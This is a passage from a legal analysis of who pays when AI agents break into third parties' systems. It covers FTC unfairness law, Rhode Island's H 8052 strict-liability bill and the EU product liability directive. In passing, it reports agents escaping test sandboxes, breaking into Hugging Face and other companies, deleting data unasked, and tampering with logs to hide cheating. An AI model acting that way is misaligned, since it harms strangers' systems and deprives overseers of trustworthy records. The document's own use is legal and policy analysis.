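Consumer protection law avoids most of these difficulties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent in either case. If a supplier advertises that its agent never leaves the customer's own files, and the agent does, the advertisement may be deceptive even if everyone at the supplier believed it.

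The FTC has already used the unfairness rule against companies with poor computer security. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and obtained payment details of more than 600,000 customers. The FTC sued Wyndham, which argued that it had no fair notice of what the law required. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the case proceed and observed that Wyndham was certainly on notice after the second break-in. An earlier incident is more useful to the FTC than to a prosecutor, because the agency must show only that the company's precautions were unreasonable, not that anyone knew another incident was coming.

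Section 5 applies less clearly to the break-ins of 2026 than to Wyndham. The agents mostly injured businesses, so the FTC would have to point to harm to consumers, such as the misuse of Hugging Face users' credentials. The haulier couldn't bring the case itself, because only the FTC can enforce Section 5. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC cannot recover money for consumers through its main route to a court injunction, although slower routes remain. An FTC case could therefore force an operator to change its practices but leave the haulier to pay for all the repairs.

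### The inquiry and Ferguson's remarks

Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, saw no need for new laws until existing ones had proved insufficient. Ferguson also accused companies of describing agents as though they were people to avoid liability for what the companies had caused. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

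The Ninth Circuit had also called Perplexity's agent a tool, but customers were the ones using it, so Perplexity escaped liability under the CFAA. OpenAI was using its own agents, and under Ferguson's approach it answers for them.

Within a week, reports emerged that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the evaluator whose staff had helped study the Hugging Face attack. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the investigation reportedly focuses on safety controls for agents, the handling of consumer data and incidents in which agents operated outside their sandboxes.

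The FTC has not yet accused any of the companies of breaking the law. Leading AI developers made voluntary safety commitments at the White House at the end of September, which may also give the agency something new to enforce. Zweifel-Keegan expects the FTC to watch whether the developers keep those commitments. If a company publicly promises to monitor its agents and then doesn't, the FTC could call the promise deceptive.

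### Do the logs show agents doing as told?

Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Together with his remark about tools, this implies that an agent's logs will show it was following someone's instructions. The published incident reports only partly support this.

Anthropic's tests come closest. People told Claude to break into a fictional company, the prompt set no limits on where it could look, and it broke into a real company with the same name. Two incidents involving customers' own agents fit less well. Nobody at PocketOS had asked the agent to delete anything, and the Australian gym member had asked whether his agent could move him up the waiting list but hadn't told it to remove anyone.

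The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest counterexample, because the agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognized it was outside their task. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at the Senate hearing that the agents also spent days trying to conceal their cheating, according to Liu. They tried to interfere with logs and disguise how they had completed their tasks. An audit trail is less reliable if the agent can alter it. It may also be incomplete, because records can be split between a user's device, the user's account and the AI provider's systems, as ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Amazon Injunction* notes.

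Ferguson's argument about OpenAI's employees is stronger. By the company's own account, they looked at an alert in June and let the run continue, then restarted the tests in July. That could be enough for a violation of Section 5, because the FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone told the agents to attack. His conclusion that companies should answer for their agents can therefore be right even when the agents disobeyed instructions.

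Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need tamper-proof logs of who authorized each task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied. In a CFAA case, the retailer could use such logs to prove that it had told the agent to stay within the company's files. They would help less with the FTC, which could use them to show that the retailer had left the internet connection open.

### The Rytr dissent

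Ferguson had been on the other side of an argument about AI tools in 2024, when the FTC imposed a consent order on Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented, and fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined him. He argued that an unfairness case requires proof of substantial injury, and that the FTC was punishing a developer because other people could misuse a general-purpose tool. The FTC vacated the order in 2025, when Ferguson was chairman.

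The dissent is consistent with his remarks about agents. Any false reviews would have come from Rytr's customers, and in his view the FTC had not shown the harm the law requires. OpenAI, by contrast, was running its agents itself, and they actually broke into another company.

But AI companies can now cite Ferguson's 2024 dissent in the Rytr case. If an agent tries to plant malicious code and a maintainer rejects it, as happened in the UK AI Security Institute's test, the FTC would struggle to show the substantial injury that Ferguson demanded. The dissent would also help a developer that only sold the retailer its agent. Like Rytr, that developer would have supplied a general-purpose tool for others to use, so Ferguson's reasoning would place responsibility on the retailer first, unless the developer had made false claims about what the agent would do.

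## Rhode Island's bill and the case for liability without fault

Under Ferguson's reasoning about general-purpose tools, the haulier would claim against the retailer first. A Rhode Island bill would instead make the developer of the agent's model pay, even if the developer had been careful. The bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), or H 8052, is barely two pages long.

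In 2025 Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson sponsored an earlier version of the bill to deal with "accidental harms from AI", in which a system does something harmful that its user never intended. According to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), victims of such accidents are unlikely to have a claim against the user and will struggle to prove that the developer was negligent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who advocates strict liability for AI, endorsed the bill.

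None of these bills got out of committee. In February 2025, a House committee recommended holding the first for further study (FastDemocracy, *HB 5224*, 2025). The Senate version met the same outcome in March (BillTrack50, 2025). Carson and three colleagues introduced H 8052 on February 27, 2026. The House Judiciary Committee recommended further study on March 26, the last action listed in BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026).

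### How a claim would work

Suppose the retailer had closed the internet connection, but the agent escaped through a flaw nobody knew about and broke into the haulier's server anyway. If H 8052 were law and the haulier sued the developer, it would have to meet three conditions:

1. The AI system caused the injury, and the link is close enough for the law to recognize. The agent overwrote the booking database, so this is easy. The bill doesn't define "injuries", though, and the developer might argue that lost bookings don't count.
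2. The system's conduct would amount to negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human of sound mind had done the same. A clerk who logged in to a stranger's server and overwrote its data would meet this test.
3. The conduct was neither intended by the user nor a consequence of the user's negligence. The same must be true of any intermediary that "fine-tuned, scaffolded, or otherwise modified" the system. The retailer was careful this time, so the haulier passes.

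The developer would then be liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised". The bill excludes only defamation claims.

Some torts depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. For these torts, the jury would ask whether a person who acted as the agent did, in similar circumstances, would have had that state of mind. If so, the law presumes that the agent had it too, and the jury must accept this presumption unless the developer's evidence persuades it otherwise. The developer can't argue that software has no mental states, but it could, for example, use the logs to argue that the agent mistook the haulier's server for one of the retailer's own.

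Gilrein (2026), writing for the industry group TechNet, calls this presumption "an unworkable legal fiction" because AI systems generate outputs from statistical patterns. But a jury can apply it without believing that the agent has a mind. It only has to decide what a person would have been thinking, which juries do routinely.

### Two defenses that may protect too much

The developer can escape liability by proving that its model met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. This defense would cover a diagnostic system that missed a disease a careful doctor would also have missed, but not an agent that broke into a server, since no careful clerk would do that. The other defense covers a "capabilities failure", in which the system does its job worse than the user expected but does nothing that would be a tort or crime if a human did it. An example is an agent that merely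 fails to finish the report by Monday.

In the 2025 version, these were defenses to strict liability only. H 8052 makes them "absolute" and extends them to liability under the common law and existing statutes, so they could eliminate claims that victims have today. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, discusses vicarious liability rather than this bill, but one of its examples shows the danger. A user asks a model whether a mushroom is edible. The model consults a database that its developer carelessly supplied, says yes, and the user falls ill. The model may have behaved as a careful person would, since it had no reason to distrust the database. Under H 8052, that could defeat even an ordinary negligence claim against the developer.

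The defenses in H 8052 apply to a "covered model", a term the bill never defines. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) defined it mainly as a model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. H 8052 dropped that threshold and covers AI systems of any size, but it kept the old term. A court would probably read the term to mean any AI system, though it could decide that the defenses protect nobody.

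### A developer's bill, and a contractor's mistake

H 8052 creates no new liability for operators as such, but an operator that fine-tunes a model counts as a developer under the bill and could be strictly liable. In the original version of the haulier's case, the break-in resulted from the user's negligence, because the retailer's engineer forgot to close the connection. The strict claim against the developer would therefore fail, and the haulier would have to prove negligence, most naturally against the retailer.

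Suppose a developer hires a contractor to set up a test of its agent, and the contractor carelessly leaves internet access open, as someone did in the tests that Irregular built. The agent then does $1,000,000 of damage to a stranger. If a jury in an ordinary negligence case put 80 percent of the fault on the developer and 20 percent on the contractor, the developer's final share would be $800,000. Under H 8052, the contractor's 20 percent share of the fault could eliminate the strict liability claim against the developer entirely.

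Whether it would do so depends on three pieces of wording:

- **"User"** has no definition. A contractor that ran the agent would probably be a user, while one that only prepared the network might not be.
- **"Scaffolded, or otherwise modified"** refers to changes to the AI system. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and take actions. Opening a network connection arguably changes only the agent's surroundings, but it also changes what the agent can do.
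- **"A consequence of negligence"** doesn't say whether negligence must be the main cause. The agent couldn't have got out through a closed connection, so its break-in was a consequence of the contractor's lapse. It was also a consequence of how the developer had trained the model.

If the contractor was a user or an intermediary, the developer has the better argument, because the bill uses the phrase "a consequence" and doesn't provide for dividing fault by percentage. A judge might still read these words narrowly, since otherwise developers could escape liability by finding any small mistake further down the chain.

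The bill also lists the absence of such negligence as a condition of the claim, not as a defense, so the victim would probably have to prove it. A victim who sued both the developer and the contractor would then be arguing in the first claim that the contractor was careful and in the second that it was careless. American courts allow such alternative claims, but a jury may find them confusing.

Some exclusion of this kind is reasonable. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that negligently fine-tunes a developer's model for diagnosing rare diseases. He doubts that any court would make the developer pay for the resulting misdiagnosis if the developer had no reason to suspect the university of carelessness. But a legislature could protect the developer by having it pay the victim and then recover the money from the university. H 8052 instead shields the developer from paying, so the victim bears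 the loss whenever the careless party can't pay.

A developer that runs its own agent, as OpenAI did, is also the user. Under the exclusion, OpenAI could therefore defeat a strict liability claim only if its own negligence had led to the break-in, which would give Hugging Face most of what it needed for a negligence claim.

### What strict liability adds

Economists usually compare negligence and strict liability by asking what each rule encourages a company to do. Suppose a company wants to run a hacking test that is worth $80,000 to it. Without precautions, the agent has a 2 percent chance of escaping and doing $10 million of damage to strangers, an expected loss of $200,000. Sealing the test environment costs $50,000 and cuts the chance to 0.5 percent, leaving an expected loss of $50,000. The seal prevents $150,000 of expected loss, more than it costs, so a careful company buys it. A separate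 set of machines would cost another $60,000 and cut the chance to 0.2 percent. That would prevent only $30,000 more in expected loss, so a careful company does without it.

Under negligence, a company that has sealed the agent's environment owes nothing if the agent escapes anyway, so strangers bear the remaining risk. Strict liability shifts that risk to the company.

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
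|---|---|---|
| Value of the test to the company | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost of sealing the environment | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Expected payments to victims | $0 | −$50,000 |
| Result for the company | +$30,000 | −$20,000 |

The company buys the same precautions under both rules. Gilrein's claim that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in safety is wrong in this example, because a strictly liable company that skipped the seal would expect to pay victims $200,000 instead of $50,000. But under negligence the company runs the test even though its total cost to everyone ($100,000) exceeds its value, whereas under strict liability it cancels the test or looks for a cheaper precaution that no court would have thought of requiring.

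Weil illustrates this argument in *Your AI Breaks It?* with a car accident. If he ran someone over in his SUV, a court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. He expects courts to treat AI developers the same way, examining their precautions but not their decision to train and release a poorly understood system. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil adds that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", so a court could not name a precaution the developer should have taken.

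Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find it negligent to engage in an activity at all, however carefully it is done. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court accepted that a company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued that a model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

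He is probably right about the most dangerous activities, since a jury can understand that a company shouldn't have run a particular hacking test. Weil's point is stronger for ordinary work. No court would ask whether the retailer's report on delivery prices was worth a tiny risk to strangers. But across millions of such tasks the tiny risks add up, and no one is ever held liable for them under negligence law.

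### Useful work that nobody would pay for

The main objection to strict liability is that it makes companies pay for all the harm they cause, even though they don't collect all the benefits they create. Suppose the hacking test also reveals flaws that other companies can fix, which is worth $40,000 to them. The test's total value is now $120,000 against costs of $100,000, so it is worth running. But a strictly liable company would still lose $20,000 on the test and would cancel it. Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is especially serious for general-purpose models because their benefits spread so widely.

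Weil's answer is to subsidize the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. A $40,000 grant would make the test worthwhile again. Ramakrishnan doubts that legislators could design subsidies precisely enough, because a developer that receives a general payment could still switch off a useful feature that might lead to lawsuits. This objection is convincing for a chatbot with thousands of uses, but less so for hacking tests, which governments already run themselves and could easily commission.

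H 8052 is also narrower than the general rule that Ramakrishnan criticizes. He describes a model that teaches a beginner to code so well that the beginner hacks into a cryptocurrency wallet. The developer wouldn't be liable under H 8052, because the user intended the theft. Rose (2026), a member of Rhode Islanders for Personal Privacy who supported the bill, rejects the broader idea that a new industry deserves protection from the courts.

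Open models are a harder case because, as Gilrein points out, a developer could be strictly liable for a stranger's deployment that it knew nothing about and couldn't control. A company that sells access to its model can raise the price to cover the risk, but one that gives its model away can't. The bill would probably discourage some open releases, and its supporters have to accept that drawback.

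### Companies that can't pay

A company that can't pay for a disaster has little reason to care how large the disaster is. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability, and gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. In the example, a $10 million safety program leaves a 1 percent chance of disaster, and a $50 million program leaves a 0.5 percent chance.

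Under strict liability, the developer can't lose more than its $5 billion, so its expected liability is $50 million with the cheap program and $25 million with the better one. It won't spend an extra $40 million to save $25 million. Under negligence, if a court would accept the better program as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing. The cheap program would cost it $60 million, including expected liability, so it chooses the better one.

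But Ramakrishnan's example also includes a $200 million program that cuts the chance to 0.1 percent and is by far the best for society. If courts required it, a purely self-interested developer would still choose the cheap program, because $60 million is less than $200 million. A negligence rule helps only if the required precautions cost less than the bankruptcy they prevent.

The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's proposal to supplement strict liability with compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. Weil would also have courts award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the disaster that might have happened. He concedes that this depends on having enough near misses. If there were 1,000 for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover a harm 1,000 times as large as a company could insure.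 If there were only ten, the damages would probably be too weak to prevent the worst disasters.

The break-ins of 2026 did far less damage than this, and a large laboratory could pay for them. A small operator or contractor with few assets is the more immediate problem for hacked companies. Compulsory insurance would help there too, although Gilrein warns that liability under H 8052 would be hard to insure. Haykel also discusses a no-fault compensation scheme, which would pay victims quickly regardless of who was to blame.

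### Careless victims

If the developer always pays, the haulier may have less reason to keep its password secret. But strict liability can take the victim's fault into account. In *Fiske v. MacGregor* (1983), the Rhode Island Supreme Court held that comparative fault applies to strict product liability claims. H 8052 doesn't mention the victim's fault, and its sponsors could add a sentence to remove any doubt about whether it counts.

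The haulier would also still have good reasons to protect itself. Human hackers look for exposed passwords too, and most are hard to find and sue. Even if the haulier were awarded full compensation, it would still have gone two days without bookings and waited a long time for its money.

### Could courts do this without a statute?

American courts already impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" or "ultrahazardous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite. After the OpenAI break-ins, Porcaro (2026) argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that advanced AI belongs in this category, because some risk to computer systems remains whatever precautions a company takes. He suggested that a hosting provider and a model's user might be jointly and severally liable. He admitted that courts have traditionally applied strict liability for ultrahazardous activities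 to physical harm, not stolen data or financial loss.

Ramakrishnan identifies more obstacles. Courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to those who sell dangerous things, as opposed to those who use them. The latest Restatement also excludes activities in common usage, and powerful AI is becoming more common. These obstacles matter less for a laboratory that runs its own hacking tests with the safeguards off, because it is using the model, not selling it, and few companies do such work.

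But even there, a court would ask whether the activity stays highly dangerous when everyone takes reasonable care. Many of the 2026 incidents involved an open connection, missing monitoring or an ignored warning, which suggests better care would have prevented much of the harm. Ryan Calo's prediction that judges won't impose strict liability on AI makers under current law therefore seems sound. That doesn't count against a bill, since a legislature that wants strict liability would probably have to enact it.

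### A presumption of negligence as a middle course

Ramakrishnan would rather change negligence law so that victims need less evidence. He would let a jury infer that a developer was negligent if its model did something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort for a human, or that clearly violated people's safety expectations. A stronger version would require the jury to find against the developer unless the developer proved that it had taken care. One of his reasons is that victims may struggle to find expert witnesses, because many independent experts used to work for the leading laboratories, may still own shares in them, or need their permission to study new models.

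A legislature could apply the stronger version to operators. A retailer that had left the connection open would be liable, but if it had closed the connection and monitored the agent, the haulier would bear the loss. In the hacking test example, the company would still go ahead with the test, because it could prove that it had sealed the environment. A presumption of negligence spares the victim from having to prove negligence but leaves the victim with the remaining $50,000 risk.

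This seems a good compromise for most office agents, since it addresses the carelessness behind many of the known incidents without holding careful companies liable for bad luck. The case for going further is strongest for hacking tests, where the operator knowingly creates an unusual danger for strangers.

The presumption would also work well alongside H 8052. If the retailer couldn't prove that it had been careful, it would pay. If the retailer did prove it, the haulier could use the same evidence to show that no user had been negligent, and claim from the developer. The haulier would need to sue the retailer and the developer together, because two juries might disagree about whether the retailer had been careful.

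The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) opposed H 8052 on the principle that whoever controls a step in an AI model's development should be responsible for it. This principle is a reasonable way to divide the final loss, but it doesn't help a haulier that can't tell which step went wrong.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, offers state legislatures a different approach. Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would classify the most capable AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Like California's AB 316, it would rule out the defense that a model acted autonomously. It would also rule out the defense that the model acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design.

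Under the bill, the victim would still have to prove that the model was defective. Courts would have to consider whether people could realistically monitor and stop the model, how well the developer had tested it, and what security measures were in place. Developers would have to keep relevant records for at least six years. If a developer failed to produce them, a court could assume the facts least favorable to the developer on the points those records would have covered.

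The contractor's carelessness would be much less of an obstacle to the victim's claim under this bill than under H 8052. A developer can avoid being treated as the manufacturer only by proving that someone else substantially altered the model in a way the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning and configuration don't count as substantial alteration. If the model was defective, the developer and the contractor could be jointly and severally liable for the $1,000,000, with a right to contribution. The bill also voids any contract that makes another company indemnify the developer, but it lets the developer indemnify others.

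Operators may face more liability than the bill's publicity suggests. Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) says that liability falls only on frontier developers, but it also lists distributors and deployers among those who can be jointly and severally liable. The retailer would be a deployer. If the model was defective and the open connection helped cause the break-in, the haulier could seek the whole award from the retailer. This is unclear, however, because the bill makes each company liable "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause, which sounds more like several liability, where each company pays only its own share.

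Product liability may also be poorly suited to tests inside a laboratory, because it usually concerns products that a company has sold or released. Ramakrishnan argues that it can't cover a model that escapes from its developer's own testing environment. The model bill treats frontier models as products "for all purposes" of a state's product liability law, but it doesn't clearly remove any requirement that the developer release the model first. A court could therefore decide that the bill doesn't cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

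## The European Union's product liability directive and its abandoned AI liability directive

The European Union has a law broadly like the one the Future of Life Institute proposes for American states. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, even if they were careful. A directive tells member states what their own laws must achieve, and they had until December 9, 2026 to adopt this one. It covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products launched on that day under neither the new rules nor the old ones. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

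The new rules take effect too late to cover the break-ins of July 2026. They could still cover an older agent after a major update, because Article 8 treats anyone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, and the modified product then counts as new.

### Who is liable, and for what

Article 4 defines software as a product. In the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles, the European Parliament and Council add that this includes software customers use over the internet, and that companies providing AI systems count as manufacturers. Article 8 makes several parties liable:

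- The manufacturer of the product, and the manufacturer of any defective component that made it defective. The model inside an agent would probably be such a component.
- The importer and the manufacturer's authorized representative, if the manufacturer is outside the EU. If there is neither, the company that stores and ships the product is liable.
- Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into use.
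- A distributor that can't name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. The same applies to some online marketplaces.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Warnings alone don't make a dangerous product safe. Courts must consider the product's ability to learn after its release, the other products people will probably use with it, and any cybersecurity rules that apply.

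Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm this behavior causes, even if the manufacturer argues that the AI acted on its own. This is similar in effect to California's AB 316, but the directive goes further because the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness.

The one defense based on surprise, in Article 11(1)(e), exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. After the disclosures of 2026, a developer would struggle to prove that agents' tendency to break out of their limits was undiscoverable. Member states may also exclude this defense in some circumstances, and Finland plans to, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

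### When a court must presume a defect or its effect

The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which would be difficult without access to the agent's logs. Article 9 therefore requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. Article 10 adds several presumptions, which the defendant can rebut.

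| What the court presumes | When | Article |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose the evidence | 10(2)(a) |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | 10(2)(b) |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | 10(2)(c) |
| The causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | 10(3) |
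| A defect, the causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that the point in question is likely | 10(4) |

Article 10(4) will probably matter most for AI. Recital 48 gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to prove that a defect caused the damage. The claimant only has to argue that this is too difficult and show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely contributed to the damage. Many national courts otherwise expect a high degree of probability.

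A court must presume that a product is defective if the law requires it to record its own operation and it can't. An obvious malfunction also triggers the presumption, and an agent's break-in might count as one, but the example in the recitals is a glass bottle that explodes. The developer could reply that its agent did only what the operator's settings allowed.

### A security flaw that someone else exploited

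Suppose a woman keeps her family photos in a storage program on her home computer. The program has a security flaw that its manufacturer has known about for months but hasn't fixed. While looking for delivery prices, the retailer's agent gets in through the flaw and deletes the photos. She pays a specialist €2,000 to recover them.

A known, serious flaw that the manufacturer left unfixed is probably a defect, though not every flaw is. The manufacturer can't argue that the program was safe when it was sold, because Article 11(2) removes that defense if the defect is a missing security update within the manufacturer's control. It can't blame the agent either. Under Article 13(1), a third party's contribution to the damage, such as exploiting a security vulnerability (the example in recital 55), doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability toward the victim, so the manufacturer owes her the full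 €2,000.

If the agent was also defective, its manufacturer is liable for the same damage. Article 12(1) makes the two companies jointly and severally liable, and Article 14 lets the one that pays her seek recourse from the other, in shares set by national law. A small software company can agree by contract that a manufacturer that builds its software into a product will not seek recourse from it, but under Article 15 no contract can limit what the victim receives. The liability caps that PocketOS faced would therefore not affect her.

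Under Article 13(2), a court can reduce the award if she was herself at fault, for instance by ignoring an update that would have fixed the flaw. If the court put a quarter of the blame on her, she might receive €1,500.

The case would be harder if the flaw were unknown. The storage company could try to prove that nobody could have discovered it, but the agent did. That defense looks weak if the company could have run a similar model on its own code before the break-in.

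The retailer may pay less than the storage company, even though the retailer's agent deleted the photos. Article 14 covers recourse only among companies that are liable under the directive, and a retailer that merely runs an agent isn't one of them. The storage company would have to rely on national rules about contribution to recover anything from the retailer. So the storage company could pay first, and the retailer later or not at all. This helps the woman, who knows whose program she was using but may not know whose agent got in, but it gives the retailer little reason to close its internet connection.

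### Why companies and most operators fall outside it

The haulier couldn't use any of these rules, because Article 5 gives the right to compensation only to natural persons, meaning human beings. Hugging Face and PocketOS would have had no claim either. A company can't claim for its own loss, although an insurer that has compensated an injured person can take over that person's claim.

The haulier's claim would still fail if the haulier were one self-employed driver. Article 6 covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property that the owner uses exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes, such as a booking database. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy don't trigger liability by themselves, and copying data doesn't count as destroying it.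 The Australian gym member who lost a place in a queue would have suffered none of the listed kinds of damage.

The retailer also falls outside the directive as long as it only runs an agent that someone else made. It would count as a manufacturer if it put its own name on the agent or developed one for its own use. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable if the agent injures people, even if the company is not at fault, but not if the agent loses them money.

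Modifying the agent could have the same effect. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, Article 4 says the modification must change the agent's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must create a new hazard or increase the risk. Retraining the agent to operate warehouse machinery might qualify. Forgetting to close an internet connection probably doesn't, since developers expect customers to connect office agents to the internet.

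Hacking tests are another gap in the directive. A laboratory that runs its own agent is a manufacturer, but Article 11(1)(a) exempts it from liability if it proves that it neither placed the agent on the market nor put it into service. "Putting into service" means the first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A test on machines in California presumably doesn't count, even if the agent damages a computer in Spain. A court might count a test in Ireland as commercial activity, because laboratories test models they intend to sell.

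### Slow adoption

By about August 2026, only three of the 27 member states had adopted the directive into national law, according to the law firm Reed Smith: Hungary in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July 2026. Another twelve had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Covington (2025), another law firm, listed the same three adoptions in a survey updated on August 17, 2026.

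Germany has since joined them with a law that applies from December 9, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Hesse, 2026). That makes at least four countries, and others with drafts may have finished in the autumn. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

These delays matter to victims because EU law generally doesn't let one private party enforce a directive directly against another. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person has to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

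### The presumption that would have reached operators

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), a companion proposal that never became law, would have covered the haulier. It dealt with fault-based claims against providers, developers or users, and the victim could be a company as well as a person, according to the Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022). "User" meant whoever ran the system, so it included the operator.

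Article 4 of the proposal told courts to presume that the defendant's fault had led to what the AI did, if three conditions held. In the haulier's case they would have worked like this:

1. **Fault.** The retailer breached a duty of care directly intended to prevent this kind of damage. The haulier would normally have to prove the breach. With a high-risk system, the court would presume it if the retailer disobeyed an order to disclose evidence.
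2. **Likely influence.** It is reasonably likely that the breach affected the agent's behavior. The Commission's own example was a breach of a duty to limit where an AI system operates, followed by damage outside those limits. An agent that strays from its company's files into a stranger's server fits this almost perfectly.
3. **Damage.** The agent's behavior caused the haulier's loss. The overwritten database proves that.

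The retailer could then rebut the presumption by showing that its mistake couldn't have caused the login, perhaps because the agent got out through a different route. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption would apply only if the court found it excessively difficult for the haulier to prove the link.

The rule was modest because it presumed only the causal link, not the fault. It would add little where an engineer had left a connection open, since the causal link there is fairly obvious. It would help much more if the retailer had ignored an instruction to have a person approve every login, and nobody could tell whether that person would have stopped the login in question.

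A private user who bought an AI system and simply started it for its intended purpose would not have faced the presumption, unless they interfered with how it ran or failed to set its operating conditions when they should have. Andrew, whose agent removed another gym member from a waiting list, could have argued that he had only asked it a question.

The Commission also planned to review the law after five years and consider strict liability (liability without fault) for operators, combined with compulsory insurance, as the European Parliament had suggested in 2020. Most businesses that answered the Commission's consultation thought strict liability disproportionate, but more of them supported easing the burden of proof.

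### Why the Commission withdrew the proposal

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The withdrawal became official that October, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The announcement came shortly after US vice president JD Vance criticized European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. American pressure may have contributed, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) argues that the proposal's prospects did not look good even before the summit. Parliament's consumer protection committee had called the proposal premature and unnecessary. In December 2025, the legal affairs committee rejected a proposal to sue the Commission over the withdrawal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

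Supporters and opponents of the AI liability directive both argue that their position prevents a patchwork of national rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice president for technology, said that the proposal would have produced fragmented rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). She has a point, because the proposal left the definition of fault to each country and allowed rules more favorable to victims. But the EU already had 27 different liability laws, said Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the proposal through Parliament, according to Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. After the Commission announced the withdrawal, Voss accused it of choosing a "Wild West approach", according to the law firm Wiggin.

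Voss has the better argument on fragmentation. The Commission itself warned in 2022 that countries would write their own rules if the EU didn't act, and it named Italy as one of the countries planning to do so. Italy's presumption of causation has applied since September 30, 2026.

The agent break-ins revived the dispute. In a parliamentary debate on October 22, 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed "big reluctance" among national governments and said the AI Act and the new product liability rules already covered some aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The Swedish center-right member Arba Kokalari opposed more regulation while European developers were falling behind American and Chinese ones. The Dutch Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a new liability act that also covers testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026,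 *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

Síkela was probably right that the proposal lacked the votes. His point about existing law is weaker, because companies can't claim compensation under the product liability rules and most operators can't be sued under them. The AI Act lets regulators fine a company, but a fine doesn't compensate anyone, as Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the act, told Soares's publication. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems* reports that a study Parliament published in July 2025 found both the abandoned proposal and the new product liability rules insufficient, and recommended strict liability for high-risk systems.

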